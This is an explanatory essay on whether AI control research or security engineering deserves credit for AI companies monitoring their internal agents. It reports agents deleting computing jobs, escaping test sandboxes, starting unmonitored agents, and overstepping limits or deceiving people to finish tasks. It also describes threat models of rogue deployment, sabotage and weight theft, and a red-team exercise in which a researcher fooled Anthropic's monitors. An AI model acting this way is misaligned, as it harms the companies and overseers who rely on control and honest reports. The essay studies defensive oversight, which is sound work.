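# Who gets the credit for monitoring AI agents inside AI companies: AI control research or ordinary security engineering?

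## The dispute and the ideas needed to judge it

Companies that develop AI models also use them in their own work, and several now monitor what the models do there. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a prototype at Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, that reviews the work of the company's coding agents after the fact and passes suspicious cases to staff. By June 2026 the company had analysed a million coding tasks. In its wider plan, the AI Control Roadmap, more trusted AI models review the agents' work, and the company treats the agents roughly as it would treat an employee who might turn against it.

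The plan draws on both AI control and computer security. Its name comes from AI control, a line of safety research that has gone by that name since 2023. Google DeepMind based the plan's list of threats on ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that the American nonprofit MITRE maintains for security teams. The announcement's signers include Rohin Shah, who leads a safety and alignment team at the company, and Four Flynn, its vice president for security and privacy. Some people credit control research with practices like this one. Others answer that security staff would have built much the same thing as soon as agents began to work with company code, even if no one had written a paper about it.

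### The terms

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. A coding agent, for example, may find a bug, edit the code and run the tests. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own AI models inside the company, including unreleased ones. An AI developer might, for example, have an unreleased model write the code for the company's next experiments. An agent deployed internally works close to what the company most wants to protect, including the systems that train later models.

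Security engineering is the established practice of protecting computer systems through access limits, logging, detection and incident response. One everyday example is a rule that engineers must get a colleague's approval before changing live code. Insider threat means harm by someone who already has authorised access to an organisation's systems, such as a bank teller who steals from customers' accounts. Organisations have long had routines for this. Kelly (2025), in *[Fireside Chat] Control & Computer Security*, drew on a career as an FBI special agent to describe vetting before employment, monitoring during it and a plan for when something goes wrong. Abuse detection deals with customers or outsiders who misuse a service, usually with automated classifiers and human review. For example, a classifier flags an account that keeps asking a chatbot for help with fraud, and a reviewer closes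 the account.

AI control is research on keeping AI systems from causing serious harm even if they are misaligned and try to cause it. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend. For example, a control researcher might assume that a coding agent will try to damage the company's software, and measure how often the company's checks would stop it.

Alignment is the older and larger field, and it tries to keep models from having harmful goals. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* treats alignment and control as separate lines of defence, so that a scheming model (one that secretly works against its developers) can cause a catastrophe only if both have failed. Control is attractive in practice because it relies on judging a model's abilities rather than its motives. Nobody can yet read a model's intentions reliably, but a team can attack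 a given set of safeguards to test, at least roughly, whether the model could get past them.

*ControlConf 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI on a conference about AI control, defines control both as an approach to assessing risk and as the class of techniques that might pass such an assessment. A company that has one model review another's code is using the kind of technique that control researchers study, but it may never have run the assessment. Someone who counts techniques will therefore see AI control in more companies than someone who looks for the assessment.

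### Where the term came from

Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety and security, coined the term "AI control" in December 2023, according to an explainer from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. CSET is not fully independent, because one of the explainer's writers had worked with a Redwood team on a later control paper. The words are certainly older. By February 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano had a blog called "AI control", which *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* indexes on a forum for alignment researchers. In November of that year he published a post comparing related terms, *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (2016). In that period writers also used "the control problem" for the whole problem of AI systems whose goals differ from their operators' goals, with alignment as one way to solve it. Redwood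 used "control" more narrowly, for the safeguards that should still hold once alignment has failed.

Redwood does not claim to have been the first to think of containing an AI system. In the same essay, its staff recall that when machine-learning researchers first heard that powerful AI might seize power, they often proposed something like control as a reason for optimism. People already worried about the danger had considered and rejected such proposals because they did not account for a capable system that hides its aims, cooperates with copies of itself and works to defeat the safeguards. Redwood claims that developers can account for this behavior and still get useful protection, for a limited range of AI systems, and that a company can evaluate whether it has done so. Redwood's *AI Control Reading List* also dates only the systematic work to late 2023 and acknowledges that people had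 discussed the basic idea for some time. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Redwood's chief executive Buck Shlegeris on the 80,000 Hours podcast, spoke of "a bit of a renaissance", which seems about right. Redwood's page *AI Control* makes the stronger claim that Redwood "introduced" the research direction.

### The rival positions

People who credit control research usually begin with the order of events. Redwood says that before 2023, technical researchers who worried about scheming models either worked on alignment or didn't separate alignment from control. CSET reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published no research papers on control between January 2022 and July 2024. By May 2026, FAR.AI was describing the leading companies as "shipping control-like systems", and its examples included OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents. Redwood claims in *Pioneering threat assessment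 and mitigation for AI systems* that AI companies have built on its work.

The order of events is weak evidence by itself, because agents that could do serious work inside a company arrived in the same years and would have given anyone a reason to start monitoring. FAR.AI also ran the conference jointly with Redwood, so its summary comes from inside the field. The better argument for crediting control research is that it treated the company's own AI model as a possible attacker. Security staff work from a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. On this view, their threat models covered criminals, spies and disgruntled employees, and included the AI model mainly as something to guard from theft. Treating the model as a possible attacker changes the security problem considerably, because an agent needs the broad access of an employee and may run in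 thousands of copies, far more than human colleagues can check. Flynn told the journalist Jeremy Kahn, in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), that companies set permissions by job role, which breaks down when one agent does the work of many roles. On this argument, somebody had to think such problems through before they became urgent, and a security department busy with current incidents was unlikely to do it.

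Those who credit security engineering point to the techniques involved. CSET's own explainer lists logging, limits on an agent's communications and computing time, and giving each actor the fewest permissions it needs as ordinary cybersecurity practices that carry over to AI agents. In its founding essay, Redwood explained control by comparing it to how companies plan for some of their employees to be compromised. *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (Shlegeris, 2025) presented AI systems to a security audience as potential insider threats. "We borrow a lot from security," Shah told Kahn. These admissions carry some weight because they come from people who would gain from claiming novelty.

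The security side can also explain, without any theory of scheming, why a company would want such monitoring. CSET mentions an agent that deleted a software company's live database after being explicitly told not to proceed without approval. One such accident is reason enough to monitor agents. Shah and Flynn report that most of the events flagged by monitoring at Google DeepMind involved no hostile intent, and often came from an agent that had misread its instructions or been too eager to reach the user's goal. Monitoring that catches these mistakes is useful even if no agent ever schemes. On this account, control researchers described, a little early and in their own terms, what a competent security department was about to do.

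This side would have a stronger case if it could point to security specialists who reached the idea of the AI insider without help from control research. *I'm Sorry Dave* (April 2025) is a possible example because it treats AI systems as trusted insiders and applies the methods of personnel security, the screening and supervision of trusted staff, to them. But it appeared more than a year after Redwood's first paper and two months after Shlegeris's talk. It shows that the comparison comes easily to people with a background in personnel security, but not that they would have drawn it in 2023.

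A mixed position credits security and abuse teams with the tools, and control research with the reason to use them on a company's own models. *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, an essay in the newsletter of the alignment researcher Jan Leike, grants that having a cheaper model watch a stronger one was not fundamentally new, because many companies already ran classifiers over customer traffic to catch misuse. But those classifiers looked for users with bad intentions, while a control monitor looks for suspicious behaviour by the model. Abuse teams used a weaker model as the watcher to save money, whereas control researchers use one because they find it easier to trust.

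This mixed position could give either side too much credit. If companies extended their monitoring to their own agents because agents had deleted a series of databases, with little thought of scheming, then the reason for monitoring came from experience, and control research deserves less credit. Security deserves less if its old tools needed so much rebuilding that little of them survived.

### Priority, causation and difference

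People disagree partly because they are answering different questions: who had the idea first, who caused the companies to adopt it, and what would be missing today if a given group had never done its work. The history of natural selection shows how much the answers can differ.

Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, published the idea of natural selection in 1831 in an appendix to a book on timber for warships, where hardly anyone noticed it. Charles Darwin worked it out for himself later that decade but did not publish it for about twenty years. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace, who had reached it independently, sent Darwin an essay explaining it, and Darwin's friends had writings by both men read to the Linnean Society in London that July. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* followed in 1859 and did more than any other book to persuade naturalists that species evolve.

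Matthew published the idea first, but Darwin was mostly responsible for changing naturalists' minds. If Darwin had died in 1857, Wallace would still have written his essay within a year, and the bare idea would have reached the public at about the same time. Without the *Origin* and its great mass of evidence, however, general acceptance of evolution might have taken years longer. Counterfactual credit is the difference a contribution made, compared with what would have happened without it. Where that difference lies mainly in the date, the useful measure is the time advance, which is how much earlier something happened because of the contribution. Darwin's time advance is close to zero for the idea and possibly large for its acceptance, so how much credit he gets depends on which of the two is being judged.

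The same distinctions matter for AI agents. Priority is the easiest to establish but the least informative, because an early proposal that nobody at the companies used doesn't explain what they did. Establishing causation requires evidence such as who read which paper, who moved between groups, and which documents borrow which terms. Counterfactual credit depends on what companies would have done with the same agents, accidents and security staff but no field called AI control, which nobody can observe. For example, Google DeepMind could have taken its plan directly from control research even if it would have developed a similar one within months anyway. In that case, control research caused the adoption but made only a modest difference to it.

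The difference may also lie in one part of the practice. Shah and Flynn write that the company measures coverage, the share of agent activity that it monitors, and recall, the share of misaligned behaviour that the monitoring catches. A company without control research could log everything its agents do, and so have excellent coverage, without ever asking how much deliberate sabotage its reviewers would miss.

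### What hangs on the answer

Conceptual research of this kind produces definitions, arguments and ways of testing, which companies can use without paying for them or saying where they came from. A funder deciding whether to support such work needs to know what it changed. If control research brought monitoring forward by several years, or gave it a feature it would otherwise lack, a small group of researchers achieved a great deal for little money. If the companies were about to do the same thing anyway, the money might have done more on a problem that no security department would have taken on. Public money is involved too. CSET notes that the American government's AI Action Plan recommends a technology programme that includes AI control systems, and that the UK AI Security Institute has invited proposals in the area.

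The answer also affects what kind of work to fund. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shlegeris said he could list about 40 measures that didn't seem very hard and that together would probably remove much of the problem. He also said he had become far more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies have the time or appetite to carry out. If he is right, the scarce contribution by then was getting companies to act, and a funder should look for whoever did that, in either camp.

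*Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* recommends control to researchers partly because a good proposal could convince established security professionals, whereas alignment has no comparable profession to vouch for it. This is an advantage, but it also makes the "anyway" objection more pressing, because if security professionals readily accept a proposal, they might have come up with it themselves.

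How much credit control research deserves is a separate question from how valuable it is. *The Case Against AI Control Research* argues that control research does little to reduce the total risk to humanity, because scheming by early transformative AI is a small part of that risk. Someone could accept this and still give control research full credit for the monitoring that companies now do.

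## Describing what the companies do

People who argue about credit for "the monitoring at AI companies" may mean different practices. One company may log every command its agents run. Another may insert staged acts of sabotage into its own logs to test whether its reviewers notice. Both are monitoring, but they could easily have different origins, so a claim about credit needs to name the company, the practice and the date.

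It is hard to date when a company began monitoring its agents, because companies describe plans, prototypes and running systems in the same document. A prototype handles real data while its builders are still learning from it, and a running system is part of the company's daily operations. A plan that uses the vocabulary of control research is evidence that its writers had read that research, but only a prototype or a running system shows that the company changed what it does.

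Most public accounts come from the companies themselves, which choose what to reveal. The fullest outside account is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviews developers' safety claims.

### Google DeepMind

Most of what Google DeepMind published on 18 June 2026 is a plan. Kahn describes a 35-page technical report, which the company labels version 0.1, with about 15 measures against rogue agents. The measures range from ordinary network activity logs to reading the activity inside a model's neural network for signs of deception. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) also describes the roadmap as the company's plan for monitoring and containing its agents.

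The roadmap's threat model groups what a rogue agent might do into three broad categories. "Loss of control" includes a model setting up a hidden copy of itself that nobody monitors. "Work sabotage" includes quietly spoiling safety research, and "direct harm" includes stealing the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Shah told Kahn that an agent could also sabotage work through persuasion, by presenting flawed results and hiding the flaws. The technical report ranks this kind of sabotage among the hardest to detect.

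The plan ties safeguards to what the company's models can do. Shah and Flynn describe four levels of detection and three levels of prevention and response. Models that are better at evading detection require a higher detection level, and models that could do more damage require a higher level of prevention and response. The company currently reads its models' written reasoning, but expects this to stop being enough once models know when someone is watching or can reason without writing anything down. Delayed review is acceptable for low-risk actions that staff can undo, but a monitor would have to block something like a major cyberattack before it happened. Much of the roadmap sets out what the company should have in place when its models reach a given level, so it isn't evidence that those measures exist today.

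The prototype is narrower than the plan because it covers only coding agents. The company classifies each flagged event using the roadmap's catalogue. The figure of a million tasks comes with no time period and no total, so outsiders cannot calculate a coverage rate from it. The company measures coverage, recall and time to response, but Shah and Flynn give no values for any of them. They credit the prototype with moving the company beyond simple keyword filters and helping the company build a live monitor for an agent called Gemini Spark. That monitor lets staff respond immediately to problems such as accidental data deletion. Shah and Flynn do not say whether the monitor covers work inside Google.

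On the day of the announcement, Flynn described the work to Kahn as further along. He said that the company was "pretty far underway" and that some of the roadmap was already in production, and he mentioned access control, detection and the monitoring of written reasoning. It is unclear from his wording which of these the company had finished. The two accounts are compatible if, say, some access limits were in production while the review of coding work was still a prototype. Flynn also said he could imagine permissions that would change from minute to minute with an agent's task. It is safest to say that Google DeepMind had a working prototype by June 2026 and had started on it at some unknown earlier time.

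### Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described its monitoring in much more detail. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice version of the company's risk reports, came out on 28 October 2025. It assessed the danger of harmful actions by the models the company had deployed by that summer. The full text (Anthropic, 2025) already had sections on after-the-fact monitoring of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and on checks of proposed code changes.

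According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the monitor during the early deployment of Claude Opus 4, which was released in May 2025. Anthropic was therefore using automated review of its internal agents by about the middle of 2025, a year before Google DeepMind's announcement and about a year and a half after Redwood's first paper on control.

By February 2026 the system used Claude Opus 4.5 to check a sample of the code edits and commands that Claude Code had produced. Opus 4.5 flagged around 10,000 a week. Another model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool condensed the rest. An AI control researcher then read the summaries, along with about 20 full transcripts a week, or one for every 500 or so flags. The result therefore depended heavily on the automated filtering and summarising.

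Anthropic gave this job to a control researcher. In early 2026 it was also running security monitoring and abuse detection. Its security team separately monitored the company's servers and staff computers, with some tools from outside vendors. Anthropic says this monitoring was designed to catch outside attackers and malicious employees, though it might also hinder a misaligned model. The abuse monitors covered much of the company's internal traffic and looked for misuse such as bioweapons development, but they were not aimed at sabotage by the model either.

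The February figures also show how much a coverage rate depends on what someone counts. The monitoring applied to more than 90% of employees, but it ran on as few as 10% of their agents' code edits and commands. The monitor saw more than 10% of actions, because it also read the earlier steps of each task it checked. Each of these is a fair description of the same system, so two companies that each reported "90% coverage" might be doing very different amounts of monitoring.

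Anthropic estimated recall by showing the monitor examples of bad behaviour and counting how many it flagged. The monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks, all 37 simple ones from the UK AI Security Institute, and 98% of 46 from another group of outside researchers. It also caught all five real records edited by hand to contain sabotage. These scores are high, but nobody had adjusted the five edited records to get past the monitor, as a capable schemer would. Anthropic also says it had not tested the whole process, from an agent's action to a researcher reading about it.

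The same report covers access limits and checks on code. A second employee had to approve access to model weights, and the network restricted how fast data could leave sensitive systems. Some agents worked in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). A person had to review code before it entered the company's shared codebases, and a Claude model also reviewed it but could not block it. Other monitors could block some risky actions by agents, but Anthropic had not aimed them at its sabotage scenarios or tested them on such cases.

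Anthropic claims only modest protection from monitoring and related safeguards. It lists eight ways sabotage by a model could lead towards catastrophe, and rates the safeguards as "moderate" help against five and "weak" help against three. For several of the eight, it relies more on its finding that the model is unlikely to attempt sabotage.

In April 2026 Anthropic updated this account for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. By then two monitors, both versions of Claude Opus 4.6, covered most of the agents' work inside the company. The first read only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and the second also read the instructions and material the agent received. Control researchers now reviewed about 50 records a week. The company had also tested more of the chain by mixing five staged attacks into a day of real traffic. The later filtering stage passed four of them on.

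The update also reports a tougher test. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to get past the monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic fixed some and says that none was as severe as those it already knew about. The monitors caught most of the attacks that an AI model devised, but almost never caught the best strategy that a person devised. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that its researcher, playing the part of an AI model, could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. METR adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, and it concludes that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion holds only as long as models plan in text that a monitor can read.

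Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The first stage of Anthropic's monitoring flagged both cases, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it prioritized the routes to catastrophe, Anthropic says. Anthropic would have liked to see them. Accidental deletion is the example Shah and Flynn give for their live monitor, and a company that had started monitoring because agents kept deleting things would surely have put mass deletion near the top of its list. The missed cases are therefore some evidence that worry about deliberate sabotage shaped Anthropic's system, wherever that worry came from.

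The monitoring gaps were still causing problems in summer 2026. Anthropic's next risk report is dated 14 August 2026 and covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A post about that report on the blog rud.is (2026) describes a case in which an agent started other agents outside the monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The deletion alerted staff. Anthropic believes that the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to check. New controls would very likely have prevented the incident, but the after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover some employees and some sensitive work. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

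Anthropic could already block some risky actions by its coding agents in February, and in August it extended live blocking to its own evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computers during tests. The company built a classifier that monitors these evaluations for attempts to break out of the test environment. When the classifier detects an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic put a similar tool into its higher-risk training environments, and extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal work by its most advanced agents.

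The same post describes a large role for the security team. In early April 2026, before those incidents came to light, the team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, partly because internal agents had become too numerous for traditional access and monitoring methods. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Among other changes, the company's computing clusters now block outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it, and staff can more easily see unexpected behaviour on individual machines. By Anthropic's account, control researchers reviewed what its agents did, and the security team led the work to restrict what those agents could access.

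### OpenAI, Meta and the outside view

Most of the evidence on OpenAI and Meta comes from METR and describes all the participating companies as a group. METR studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and explained how staff used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which confidential facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report, which is dated 19 May 2026 in METR's *Featured Research*.

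METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

METR found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. The best models still needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so METR judged that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work. It also found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or deceived people to finish or appear to have finished. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power outside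 artificial scenarios. These findings fit Google DeepMind's report that most of its flags came from misunderstanding or overeagerness. In early 2026, monitoring that control researchers had designed to catch schemers would mostly have caught agents that were too eager to complete a task.

METR's account is only partly independent. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and the companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report. But any company could have withdrawn quietly before approving its confidential material, and the public might never have known it had taken part. Companies could also remove or anonymise confidential details, and METR mentioned a removal only when it thought the missing detail was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR says that it depends on good relations with the companies and that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither central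 nor easy to defend. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This last choice limits historians most, because the summary findings show that monitoring existed and sometimes worked, but not which companies did it well.

Little else is known for certain about OpenAI's practice. Anthropic mentions in its August post that OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a sealed sandbox during an evaluation. This shows that OpenAI isolated at least some of its tests, but not who reviewed its agents' everyday work. The only information about Meta comes from METR's findings about the group.

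### Eight parts of the practice

Credit is easier to judge for separate parts of the practice than for the whole. Logging records what agents do. Access limits restrict what agents can reach or change, for example by requiring approval for new code. In automated review, software checks an agent's work for signs of trouble, either afterwards or in time to block an action. Human escalation passes worrying cases to a person who can act on them.

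The other four concern how a company decides what to look for and whether its safeguards are good enough. A threat model counts here only if it includes the company's own AI model as a possible source of harm. Performance measures include coverage, recall and time to response. In adversarial testing, someone plays the misaligned agent and tries to get past the safeguards. This is more demanding than measuring recall on a fixed set of examples, because the attacker can learn from failed attempts. Anthropic's February tests measured recall, whereas METR did adversarial testing during its three weeks inside the company. In a published risk report, a company tells outsiders what could go wrong and how far its safeguards would help. Google DeepMind's roadmap doesn't qualify as one because it mainly describes what the company intends to build.

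| Part | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Network logs in the plan; the prototype needs records of coding work | Running: security logs, plus records of all reinforcement learning and most evaluations | | |
| Access limits | Partly in production or under way, according to Flynn | Running; tighter since April 2026 | A sealed sandbox for at least one evaluation, according to Anthropic | |
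| Automated review | Prototype for coding work by June 2026; live monitor for Gemini Spark | Running after the fact since about mid-2025; live blocking for some coding agents by February 2026, and in evaluations and some training by August | Only METR's finding about the group | Only METR's finding about the group |
| Human escalation | Part of the prototype | Running; about 50 records a week in April 2026 | | |
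| Threat model | Published, version 0.1 | Published, with eight routes to catastrophe | | |
| Performance measures | Three named, without values | Figures for coverage and recall | | |
| Adversarial testing | Drills in the plan | Tests by staff and by METR, by April 2026 | | |
| Published risk reports | Took part in METR's report | Its own since October 2025; took part in METR's report | Took part in METR's report | Took part in METR's report |

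A blank cell means that none of the works named in this inventory documents that part for that company. The company may still have it. FAR.AI counts OpenAI among the companies that monitor their own coding agents, so OpenAI probably does a good deal more than its column shows.

Outsiders have also checked some entries more thoroughly than others. Everything specific in Google DeepMind's column comes from its own staff. Most of Anthropic's column also comes from the company itself, but METR tested the monitoring from inside and, in March 2026, published a review of the company's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). This makes Anthropic the best case for studying where the practice came from. Generalising from it is risky, though, because a company that has control researchers review its agents and publishes their error rates may well have drawn more on control research than its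 competitors have.

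## What security and abuse teams already had

To judge what control research added, we need to know what a competent security organisation could have supplied without it. Control research got its name in December 2023, so late 2023 is the natural cut-off. The baseline is what security and abuse specialists knew how to do by then, which is more than AI companies had actually done. Kelly, the former FBI agent, said in 2025 that parts of the technology sector had not yet matured enough to protect what they were developing. This baseline is therefore somewhat generous to the security side.

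### Computer security

The principle of least privilege gives each user or program only the permissions its job requires. Security engineers usually cite *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) for it, but Seamons (2017), in slides for a university course, traces the original wording to a paper that Saltzer published alone in 1974. That wording begins "Every program and every privileged user", so the principle applied to software from the start. Saltzer and Schroeder also define a "principal", the holder of permissions, as an entity in a computer system, which can include things other than people. Existing theory was therefore enough for an engineer in 2023 who wanted to give a coding agent its own account with access to only one project.

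Their glossary also includes "confinement", a problem much closer to that of a misaligned agent. It means letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that the program cannot release it. Suppose a company runs a supplier's payroll software on its own staff records. The software needs to read the records to do its job, so the company has to allow that while stopping the software from sending them anywhere else.

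An AI agent inside a company presents the same difficulty, because it needs access to the code it might damage. In the payroll case, though, someone at the supplier would have written the theft into the program, whereas a model's misalignment is unintended. This difference matters a great deal when a security team is deciding whom to suspect, but much less for the safeguard, since a block on outgoing traffic stops the data from leaving in either case.

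Access limits cannot stop people from misusing access they need, so security teams also keep and check records. Anderson (1980), in *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance*, advised a customer on how to do this better. The customer already collected usage records from its machines every day, but it handled them along with its accounting data and produced audit trails only weekly or monthly. Anderson proposed using such records to work out "normal" ranges for system use in a single job or session. Software would then report exceptions to the security office.

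Anderson assumed that most use was harmless, and that a security office might be interested in 50 to 100 cases at a time, some of them picked at random. Anthropic's control researchers later read a similar number of records, drawn from far more activity. More than forty years before AI control had a name, Anderson also considered a user skilled enough to stay out of the audit records altogether. Where that threat was high, he suggested adding measurements from outside the monitored computer.

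Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) turned this approach into a general method that did not depend on any particular computer system. She hypothesised that security violations show up as abnormal patterns of use. The system writes an audit record whenever a subject (a user, or a program acting for one) does something to an object such as a file. From these records it builds a profile of the subject's usual behaviour, using measures such as the number of files opened in a day. It then compares new activity with the profile and applies rules that determine which departures to report.

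The comparison can be simple. Suppose an accountant opens μ files on an average day, with a standard deviation of σ. The system flags any day when the number of files, x, satisfies |x − μ| > dσ, where the security team chooses d. If μ is 40, σ is 10 and d is 4, it flags days with more than 80 files. As long as the accountant's habits stay the same, Chebyshev's inequality implies that at most 1/d² of days will trigger a false alarm, or one in sixteen here. The real rate is usually far lower. A smaller d catches more misconduct but also leads to more investigations of innocent people, and monitoring AI agents involves the same trade-off.

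A detector of this kind would work well on some of the trouble agents cause. Suddenly deleting thousands of computing jobs, or sending out an unusual amount of data, departs from an agent's profile just as it would from a person's. Sabotage that resembles ordinary work is much harder to catch this way. A harmful code change can have the same length as a harmless one, touch the same files and arrive at the same time of day, and a system that only counts events doesn't analyse the code itself. The method also works only if past behaviour was acceptable. If a model was misaligned from the day it was deployed, its misconduct is part of its profile and counts as normal.

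By the late 1980s, researchers were justifying monitoring in terms that control researchers would recognise. Lunt (1988), in *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection*, argued that no combination of technologies could stop legitimate users from abusing their authority, so auditing was "the last line of defense". She wanted automated tools because there were too many records for people to read. An American government manual from the same period, *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, recommended that auditors be able to review the history of specific processes (running programs) as well as access to particular files. Logging an AI agent's actions applies that advice directly.

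### Insider-threat programmes

Insider-threat work dealt mainly with people. In the United States, its modern form owes much to the reforms that followed Chelsea Manning's disclosures to WikiLeaks in 2010. Executive Order 13587, which President Obama signed in October 2011, required federal agencies that used classified networks to run programmes for detecting and preventing insider threats. Kelly recalls that many agencies already had similar programmes, but no uniform standards. Edward Snowden made his disclosures in 2013, while the government was still carrying out the reforms.

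These programmes cover about four million people with American security clearances, by Kelly's account, and the checks continue after they are hired. Someone may join with hostile intentions, or turn against the organisation later because of debt, trouble at home or resentment at work. An organisation with a sensitive mission should therefore assume that its vetting has failed somewhere and that a hostile insider is already present. Control researchers make much the same assumption about a model.

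Kelly recommends giving the search for insiders to a "slightly independent team", separate from the division that handles vetting. He compares this to a company's audit committee, which should not report to the people whose work it checks. The team is small and costs a fraction of the wider security programme, but it can see all the organisation's data sources. In early 2026, Anthropic divided work between control researchers and its security team in a somewhat similar way. An insider-threat specialist would have found this arrangement familiar, but the resemblance doesn't show that Anthropic copied the idea.

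Insider-threat specialists were also used to people breaking rules for harmless reasons. Kelly said that most minor violations come from employees who take shortcuts to get their work done. Google DeepMind's reviewers later found much the same among coding agents. Shlegeris, who was interviewing Kelly, pointed out that constant small violations make real malice harder to spot, a problem that investigators of human insiders had faced for years.

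Security and abuse teams had less to offer on what to do after finding a culprit. An organisation that suspects one employee can quietly take away that person's access. The FBI did this with Robert Hanssen, an agent who spied for Moscow, by moving him to a job without sensitive information before his arrest. Shlegeris noted that a company that distrusts a model has to distrust every copy at once, which is like suspecting the entire workforce. Kelly had no ready equivalent for that situation. He thought existing plans for disasters and crises might help, and he wondered what plans AI companies would make for losing control of a model.

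American insider-threat rules also mostly define an insider as a human. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a 2026 policy memo, calls this a "coverage gap". The federal definition it quotes covers anyone who uses authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security, so malice isn't required and a careless AI agent could fit. But most of the rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel". Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming and recommends that the government require similar tests, so it benefits from finding a gap. Still, anyone can check the wording of the rules, and the memo acknowledges that some are broader. If most official rules still described insiders as people in 2026, insider-threat professionals probably weren't routinely including AI models by 2023.

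### Abuse detection

AI companies had their own monitoring practice by late 2023, though they used it on customers. OpenAI released a classifier for harmful text to outside developers in August 2022. In March 2023, the company published an account of GPT-4's risks and safeguards that described using automated classifiers and human reviewers to find breaches of its rules. Reviewers' decisions in such a system can also serve as examples for improving the classifier.

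Abuse detection added classifiers that read content, which Denning's profiles did not. A language model that can judge whether a conversation is helping someone commit fraud can, with different instructions, judge whether a code change fits an agent's assigned task. The essay in Jan Leike's newsletter was right to treat these classifiers as a precedent for having one model monitor another.

Published threat reports also had precedents by then, since social-media companies had for years described the influence campaigns they removed from their platforms. In February 2024, slightly after the cut-off, OpenAI and Microsoft similarly described state-linked hacking groups whose OpenAI accounts had been closed. These public reports described how hostile users had behaved and were not meant to explain what a company's own model might do inside the company.

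Even when abuse monitors read a model's answers, they were usually meant to catch misuse by customers. In its 2025 report on stronger safeguards for its most capable models, Anthropic described classifiers that checked both users' messages and the model's replies, and blocked a narrow class of harmful information. They were designed to stop users from tricking the model into giving dangerous help.

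An abuse team that wanted to use such a classifier on the company's own agents would have had to change the classifier's instructions, which is easy, and find examples to test it on. Abuse teams see a steady supply of real offenders, but in 2023 they had no comparable collection of internal agents committing deliberate sabotage, so someone would have had to invent the cases. A team could have done that without help from control research, but it first needed a reason to suspect the model.

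### What the companies' security plans left out

The security plans that companies and their advisers published in these years show whether security staff had such a reason. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* set out how AI developers should protect advanced models from theft and misuse. It is especially useful because it appeared on 25 July 2023, about five months before Redwood's first paper on control.

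Its main recommendation is two-party control, in which no one can reach a critical system alone. Staff have no permanent access and must ask a colleague for temporary access, giving a business reason. Anthropic wanted this for every system involved in developing, training, hosting or deploying advanced models. It noted that large technology companies already used the method against sophisticated attackers and "insider risk", and that even small AI developers could adopt it. Anthropic said it was still putting these controls in place.

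Part of Anthropic's current practice clearly comes from this kind of security work. The company requires a second employee to approve access to model weights, much as the 2023 post proposed. The same rule would restrain an agent that tried to obtain the weights through an employee's account. Control research deserves no credit for the idea, since Anthropic had already published it and had taken it from ordinary security practice.

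In the 2023 post, however, the insiders are people. The model appears only as something to protect, and Anthropic did not discuss the possibility that a model might misuse its own access. Anthropic treated the post as a proper statement of its position, though a short public post may leave out much of what a company thinks in private. In *Security controls including securing model weights*, its answer to a British government request about its safety policies, the company referred readers to the post for a detailed account of its views and practices. OpenAI described its aims in similar terms that October, saying in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that it was investing in "insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased weights.

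RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied the theft of model weights much more thoroughly. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff and six other senior staff from leading AI companies, and two specialists in insider threats. They listed 38 ways to steal weights and set out five levels of security, each meant to withstand more capable attackers than the last. They published an interim version in 2023, so much of the work was done before control research was well known.

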